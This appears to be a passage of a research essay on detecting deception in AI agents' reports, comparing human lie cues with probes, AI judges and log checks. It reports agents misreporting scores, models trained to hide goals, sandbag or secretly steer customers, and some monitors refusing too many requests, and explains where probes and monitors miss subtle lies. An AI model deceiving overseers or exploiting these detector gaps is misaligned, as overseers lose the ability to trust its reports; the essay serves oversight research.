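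Knowing the right signs may not help readers much either. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people how 17 verbal cues relate to lying, then had each person judge four true and four false accounts of bad experiences. Participants answered correctly for an average of 5.5 cues, roughly what they would have got by guessing between "more", "less" and "no difference". About 60% thought that liars correct themselves more often than honest speakers, but liars do so less often.

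People with more accurate beliefs about the signs of lying found true accounts slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but found false accounts no less credible (0.01). When they had to answer "truthful" or "deceptive", even the correlation for true accounts was no longer statistically significant. The study didn't teach anyone the right cues, so training might still help. But it found no evidence that better knowledge helps people catch lies, which is what a monitor most needs to do.

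AI systems that judge human statements may share some of these weaknesses. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that language models rely too heavily on specific detail as a sign of truth. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewriting lies so that an automated detector classified them as truthful.

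### Contradiction

Self-contradiction carries over to AI systems as a sign of error without any assumptions about psychology, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true, whoever makes them. Whether it is also a sign of deception depends on how often honest speakers contradict themselves.

People rely heavily on consistency to judge whether someone is lying, and with some reason. In the study by Bogaard and colleagues, 76% of participants thought that liars are more inconsistent, a belief that research supports. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, raters judged speakers from two interviews on the same subject. Of the raters who had received no instructions, 90% mentioned consistency or inconsistency as a reason for their verdicts, and these raters were unusually accurate. Consistency was a reason for 59% of them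 to believe a speaker and for only 12% to disbelieve one.

Repeated interviews can expose a human liar because the liar has to remember the lie. Within a single conversation, a model can simply reread its earlier answers. An agent that has reported 83 can keep reporting 83, so its consistency gives a reviewer no evidence that the figure is true. Questioning does sometimes work. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the older of the two AI models gave up some of the false answers it was defending, but the newer one never did.

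Questioning the agent in a fresh conversation removes its earlier answers, which makes it easier to expose falsehoods it improvised than ones it wrote down. If the agent made up the score and left no note of it, it may make up a different one when asked again. If it saved 83 in a results file, it will probably read the file and repeat the figure.

Honest models can also give inconsistent answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a small change in a question's wording can change the answer. As an invented example, suppose that honest agents contradict themselves in 20% of repeated sessions and deceptive agents in 40%. A contradiction would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, raising a 5% chance of deception to about 10%. Consistent answers would lower the 5% to just under 4%. A contradiction still proves that at least one answer was wrong, which may be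 all the reviewer needs to know.

A better test uses one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria and varies only the pressure on the agent. Suppose the reviewer runs 20 fresh sessions and, in ten of them, tells the agent that a low score will end the project. If the agent reports 83 in eight of those ten sessions but in only one of the others, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction only about 0.3% of the time. Interviewers can't repeat an interview this way with a person, who would remember the previous one. The reviewer must be able to restart the system in the same state, and the test would miss an agent that misreports with or without pressure.

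### Motive

A visible motive can reveal far more than a speaker's behaviour. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) had 32 students describe either their favourite or their least favourite high-school course. The students had just spent 15 minutes watching a clock, which they found boring. An instructor told them they could claim to like or dislike the course, but one of these answers would mean watching the clock for another 15 minutes. All 32 gave the answer that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them.

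Other students then judged whether each speaker had lied, using different parts of the recordings.

| What the judges saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The instructions, then the speaker with sound | 99% |
| The instructions only | 97% |
| The speaker only, with sound | 58% |
| The speaker only, without sound | 51% |
| The instructions, then the speaker without sound | 76% |

The first result slightly overstates the power of motive, because the instructions also revealed whether the course was the speaker's favourite, so judges who could hear the answer could compare it with the truth. The second result doesn't have this problem, because those judges never saw or heard the speaker. The last result is the fall in accuracy that Street describes, and the silent video that caused it contained no useful information.

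Bond and colleagues acknowledge that incentives rarely determine behaviour as completely as in their experiment. They also point out that guilty and innocent murder suspects have the same motive to deny the crime. Motive helped identify lies in the experiment because it differed between liars and honest speakers.

With AI systems, the murder case is usually the better comparison. An agent may do better in training by reporting success whether its test went well or failed. If the incentive behind every report is the same, motive has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help overseers tell which reports are false, though it can help them decide which kinds of claim to check. The incentive depends mainly on whether the grading used the result itself or the agent's account of it. An agent gains nothing by inflating a score in its summary if a program reads the score directly from the log, but it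 does gain if the grader sees only the summary. The second case fits OpenAI's explanation for o3's invented actions.

The incentives in Bond and colleagues' experiment were also immediate, whereas an AI system received most of its rewards earlier, in training. A model that learned to overclaim then may keep doing so when nobody is grading it. Most reviewers, unlike the developers, don't know how the model was trained. But they can often read the agent's current instructions, including any that would penalize honesty. People judging a human speaker rarely have such a clear record of the pressures on that speaker.

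Even so, reviewers may not use information about motives when they have it. Bond and colleagues note that in the first of Blair, Levine and Shaw's studies of context, background information made judges more accurate only after the researchers had motivated them and explained what the information meant. In another experiment they describe, people learned that at most a third of a series of events would be deceptive, and saw evidence of this. Answering "true" every time would have made them right at least 67% of the time, but they trusted their own judgment and scored below 60%.

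### Comparing the report with outside evidence

Police interviewers sometimes hold back what they know, a technique called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose a camera has recorded a suspect near the scene of a crime. The interviewer doesn't mention the recording and asks the suspect to describe their whole day. An innocent person has no reason to leave out being near the scene, while a guilty one tends to avoid mentioning it or deny it. The interviewer then reveals the evidence, preferably one piece at a time, and notes where the account conflicts with it. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found liars' statements contradict the evidence more often than honest people's.

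Comparing a report with the evidence carries over fully to AI systems, because a reviewer can use a reliable log to disprove a false report however the agent produced it. Holding the evidence back matters less, because an agent can often read the same log and fit its account to it. It could still help if the reviewer has evidence the agent can't see, such as an independent rerun or a log on a separate machine. For example, a reviewer who had repeated three of 20 experiments could ask for all 20 results without revealing which three they had repeated.

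Not mentioning the discrepancy at first can also help a reviewer tell slips from deception. A reviewer who has found the wrong score could ask the agent to open the log and report the score again. An agent that had misread the line would probably now report the correct score, 79. An agent that opened the log, received 79 and still reported 83 would be contradicting clear evidence in its own transcript, which is one of the standards for a knowing falsehood. A correction would not entirely rule out deception, since being asked to look again is a hint that something is wrong.

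To catch omissions, a reviewer has to start from the log, list the events that a fair report would mention, and see whether the report mentions them. Checking every claim in the report against the log would not have exposed the repeated runs that the write-ups in Epoch AI's test left out or played down. Starting from the log takes longer, and the reviewer has to know which events matter. Human interviewers can seldom do this, because nobody keeps a complete record of a suspect's day.

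The table summarizes how each family of signs fares.

| Sign | Strength in people | Does it carry over to AI systems? | What a reviewer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeanour | Median difference of 0.10 standard deviations | No | Ignore how confident the report sounds |
| Detail and complications | 0.28 to 0.62 standard deviations | Hardly, because invention is cheap | Treat details as things to check |
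| Verifiable sources | Honest speakers offer more | Only if someone checks them | Open the source and confirm that it supports the claim |
| Plausibility and fluency | 0.23 to 1.18 standard deviations for plausibility | Weakly, because training favours likely text | Form expectations from independent records |
| Contradiction | Liars are more inconsistent | Yes for error, less so for deception | Ask in fresh sessions, with and without pressure |
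| Motive | 97% accuracy in one experiment that made it decisive | Only where incentives differ between reports | Check the claims that grading rewards |
| Outside evidence | Liars contradict it more often | Yes | Compare the report with the log, and the log with the report |

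## Can probes and AI judges catch what people miss?

A reviewer who reads a false score of 83 sees only the report. If the model that wrote it has information showing that the score is false, its internal activations may differ from those for a true statement, and probes look for such differences. A second language model can also read the report and judge it. The research on probes concerns statements by AI systems, whereas AI judges have mostly assessed statements by people.

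### How is a probe built?

At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has a list of activations, typically thousands of numbers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to turn these into a lie detector:

1. Collect about 200 simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Tell the model to act as an honest person, insert one of the statements as its reply, and record the activations at one layer. Then do the same with an instruction to act as a deceptive person.
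3. Discard the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model had received.

The regression gives each activation a weight. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A higher score means that the activations look more like those in the deceptive condition.

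The probe also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran their probes on ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those answers exceeded. Mistakes at this step can inflate a probe's measured hit rate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold code for a probe that other researchers had published in 2025, its hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. An alarm would still have a likelihood ratio of about 73, compared with 1.2 for a human judge's "lie" verdict, but only for lies like those in the test.

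Researchers often report AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 50%, and ordinary human judges would get about 56%.

### How well do probes perform?

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six fairly small models argue for either a right answer or a plausible wrong one to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and business ethics. A probe then classified each argument from the activations at its last token.

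| Model size | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | About 50% (chance) |
| 7 and 14 billion parameters | 70–80% |
| 7 billion parameters, trained to reason step by step | Over 90% |

The last row is based on a single model. The researchers had also told the models which answer to defend, so the probes may have detected the instruction to argue for something wrong. When Boxo and colleagues removed the pattern a probe had used and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe often still worked. In the larger models they could repeat this dozens of times, which suggests that arguments for right and wrong answers differed in many ways.

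The FIBS data set, which Hollinsworth and colleagues released in October 2026, is much larger and more varied. It contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Most come from existing data sets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They used these transcripts to train four kinds of probe, some of which combine activations from many tokens and several layers.

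They then tested the probes on agents that had tools, an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserted the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. The probe's score was the difference between its readings for the two answers. The probe could therefore flag an agent that had not lied, because the score was a test of whether answering "No" would have been a lie.

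| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The probes' lead over the AI monitor is larger when false alarms have to be rare. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than the monitor did. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, so the same threshold could produce many more false alarms in a new setting.

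The probes also worked when the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie. For example, they distinguished Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. Results were more mixed for eight models that researchers had trained to deny a hidden goal. The AUROC was above 90% for five of them but only 63% for one trained to do badly at maths on purpose. A much simpler method compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. It did about as well on these eight models, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe.

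One of the eight models secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but behaved normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. A probe of this kind can detect only what the model represents as false at the time, so it would probably also miss honest mistakes, such as an agent misreading the log and sincerely reporting 83.

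FIBS doesn't aim to catch statements that are true but misleading, which is a serious gap in detecting low-grade deception. The inserted questions might help fill it. A reviewer could ask "Did your report leave out any repeated runs?", insert the answer "No", and check whether the probe classifies that answer as false. The reviewer would have to know what to ask, and it is unclear how well the method would work on research reports.

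### What else might a probe be detecting?

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as a normal assistant.

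Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones quite well, but only the false answers followed an instruction to play a role, so the instructions alone distinguished the two. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction, several probes did much worse.

They also built tests that reversed relationships a probe might rely on. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer was given as "(13)", which broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeyed it. In another test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more likely continuation. The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

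| What the probe learned from | Role-play, different instructions | Role-play, same instruction | Wrong answer more likely | Wrong answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86% | 44% | 40% | 17% |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 100% | 14% |
| Paired true and false replies to the same request | 91% | 90% | 64% | 3% |
| The researchers' new probe | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

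A score far below 50% means the probe has things backwards. In the formatting test, these probes mostly rated the wrong answer that followed the instructions as more honest than the right answer that broke them. The new probe avoided this because its training data included true answers that broke instructions. Its perfect scores are less impressive than they look, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the problems they were testing for. But it also did best on the role-play answers. There are probably other accidental features that nobody has found yet. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all the reversed tests but scored only 17% on role-play with the same instruction.

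The result about likelihood is the most worrying one for small, plausible misstatements. A probe that partly measures how likely text is, rather than how honest it is, would score a reported 83 as more honest because the number is plausible, and the reviewer trusts it for the same reason.

Other studies have found similar problems. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reviews work in which probes responded to negation, writing style and the probability of the text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control test in which the inserted replies stated nothing true or false. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received, so a high score doesn't prove that a probe detects lies.

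Probes also do worse when the lying comes from training instead of an instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they held the belief. Counting lies and truths equally, the two probes they tested were right about 81% and 85% of the time when models lied on instruction, but only 65% and 52% of the time on the trained models. The FIBS probes later did much better on most of these models, so the weakness may come partly from how researchers trained the earlier probes.

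The checks on the models' reasoning matter because a denial that a model was trained to give may not be a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares such cases to a stick insect, which deceives predators without believing anything about them. If a model has only learned to produce a false sentence, a probe that doesn't flag the sentence may be working correctly.

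### Have researchers tested probes on small, plausible misstatements?

Nobody seems to have measured how a probe's output changes with the size or plausibility of a false statement. A probe that really detected knowing falsehoods might catch small ones as well as large ones. If an agent has read 79 in the log, for example, it has clear evidence against both 83 and 97.

The closest test is much less hopeful. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave models confidential information that would be awkward to reveal, then asked about it. Most of the deceptive answers they collected came from models instructed to deceive, but a few hundred came from models with no such instruction.

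| | Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the detector scores the deceptive answer above a truthful answer to the same question | 90–100% | 53–72% |
| Share flagged at the chosen threshold, 8-billion-parameter model | Nearly all | 9% |
| Share flagged at the chosen threshold, 70-billion-parameter model | Nearly all | 2% |

The spontaneous cases were subtle, misleading by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented details. In one, a refugee shelter had received only 60% of the food it was promised. The model wrote that it was meeting 82% of its commitments, then mentioned later in the answer that the delivery had been 40% short. The detector put the chance of a lie at 16% for this answer and 20% for the truthful one.

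This test can't show that subtlety caused the misses, because the spontaneous answers were both subtler and uninstructed. A detector that had learned to recognize an instruction to deceive would miss even blatant uninstructed deception. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since several answers labelled deceptive revealed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful ones. Researchers could separate the effect of subtlety from that of instruction by testing the detector on uninstructed agents that misreport figures by different amounts.

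Training probes on the kind of deception that matters may help. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with instructions for 16 types of deception, including exaggeration and partial truth, and tested them on ten existing data sets. A general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 69%. Choosing the best specialized probe for each data set raised the average to 80%, but this is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results. No single instruction worked well on every data set.

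### Can a language model judge a statement from its wording?

Probes need access to a model's activations, which outside reviewers often don't have. Anyone can ask a second language model whether a report sounds honest, but early models were a poor choice for this. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 verdicts from people and models of that time. People were right 50–53% of the time and judged 59–64% of statements true, while the models judged 67–99% true. GPT-4 also tended to assume statements were true when nobody asked it about honesty.

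A year later, the bias turned out to depend on the setting. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports on 12 experiments in which Markowitz and colleagues had more than 19,000 AI personas judge recordings of people. In one experiment, the personas recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. They were biased towards "lie" when judging interrogations and towards "truth" when judging what people said about their friends. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, add that the type of persona, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference.

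Markowitz and Levine then tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 written statements. These included hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. They told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the trials they also supplied passages from the theory's main publications. Across 39,200 verdicts, the models were right 54.6% of the time. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

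The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but a large effect on bias. Models that applied truth-default theory judged 88% of statements true, while those that applied the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, judged 32% true. The theories mostly changed the models' default answer when there was little evidence either way.

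The overall figures allow a rough comparison with people, if about half of the 700 statements were lies.

| Judge | Lies judged to be lies | Truths judged to be lies | Likelihood ratio of "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pooled studies | 47% | 39% | 1.2 |
| AI personas, one 2025 experiment | 86% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Four models, 2026 | 46% | 37% | 1.2 |

The four models did almost exactly as well as people. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but if the wording contains little evidence, a more capable reader can't extract much more. Labelled examples may help, though. Markowitz and Levine cite a study in which models did better after seeing examples of truths and lies, much as statistical formulas do. All these statements came from people, so the results may not carry over to AI reports.

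### What changes when the judge can check the records?

AI judges do much better when they can see what an agent did. The AI monitors that scored nearly 98% against the FIBS probes read the agent's commands and their results, but not its private reasoning. Their task was also easier, because the transcript contained the unauthorized actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that some well-known models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse as monitors because their providers' systems blocked too many of the requests.

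Access to an agent's reasoning also helps. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the models' reasoning was right 82% of the time on the models trained to hide something, well ahead of every other detector. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this judge. It would have less evidence if an agent left its reasons out of the text.

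The question an AI judge is asked also matters, because "Is this a good report?" encourages it to reward style. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges gave higher scores to texts that appealed to authority and lower scores to texts that expressed uncertainty, so an honest warning about a result could count against an agent. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) has its AI judge check whether a retrieved source supports a particular claim, and uses human reviewers to calibrate the judge. If an agent reports a score of 83, the equivalent would be to ask the judge what score the log shows for that run.

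An AI judge can look up the right facts and still reach the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* gives an example in which an agent had moved a database and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. Without any hint, the judge scored the work 0.99. After a false note from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work. An agent's confident summary might have the opposite effect and lead a judge to pass bad work. One precaution would be to have the judge extract the figure from the log before it sees the summary.

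### Do people act on an alert?

A detector's alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied how 373 people responded to AI verdicts on other people's statements. Each participant read ten accounts of events such as car accidents, and some of the accounts contained embedded lies. One slider showed the AI system's verdict and confidence, and participants gave their own on a second slider.

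The AI system was fictitious. The researchers generated its verdicts so that it was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told each group its accuracy rate. No real detector is known to reach 89% on such texts, and Loconte and Kleinberg's best program reached 64%.

| AI system | AUROC of the AI alone | AUROC of people who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 90% | 76% |
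| 54% accurate | 54% | 57% |

People who saw the accurate system's verdicts would have done much better by copying them. (The 76% and 90% are the chances of correctly ranking a lie against a truth, not the shares of verdicts that were correct.) People were especially reluctant to accept its "lie" verdicts. On a 100-point scale, they moved these 17 points towards "truthful" on average, but moved its "truth" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie".

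The more confident the AI was when it accused someone of lying, the more people's ratings differed from its verdict. Disagreement did not grow with confidence when the AI judged someone truthful. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and puts their slider near the middle will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But that would apply equally to both kinds of verdict, so it can't explain the difference between them. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and are wary of accusing someone without a good reason. Participants who thought they were better than the AI did deviate from it more, but this explains only part of the effect.

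Similarly, in an earlier experiment they cite, a program was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts. However, Loconte and colleagues describe a study in which people who had chosen to see an algorithm's predictions followed its accusations more readily than people who saw them automatically. A monitor who has asked for alerts may therefore take them more seriously. Reviewers may also find it easier to accuse a machine than a person, since a false accusation has fewer social consequences, but this experiment didn't test that.

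Participants could not check the accounts, so they could only compare the AI's verdict with their own impression. A monitor who handled a probe's alerts the same way would discard many correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, and that a probe catches 73% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would raise about 17 alerts, of which 7 would be correct. If the monitor reread the 17 reports and dismissed those that sounded honest, with the skill of Bond and DePaulo's judges, about 3 correct alerts and 4 false ones would remain. The monitor would have dismissed more than half of the lies the probe caught, whereas checking the logs for all 17 reports would confirm all 7.

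An alert should therefore point to something the monitor can check. "The report gives 83 but the log gives 79" is more useful than "97% likely to be deceptive", and the monitor can act on it without trusting the detector. A probe's score alone can't identify the discrepancy, but the alert could at least link to the relevant log.

This advice is practical only if false alarms are rare. In their July study, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a detector on a different data set from the one it was trained on and set it to catch 99% of the lies. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers. A person monitoring the system who got that many false alarms would probably soon stop checking the logs.

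The absence of an alert can also mislead. Suppose that 1% of reports contain subtle deception, and that a detector flags 2% of the deceptive reports and 1% of the honest ones. When the detector does not flag a report, the chance that the report is deceptive falls only from 1% to 0.99%. A monitor who checked fewer logs because the detector was running would catch fewer of these lies.
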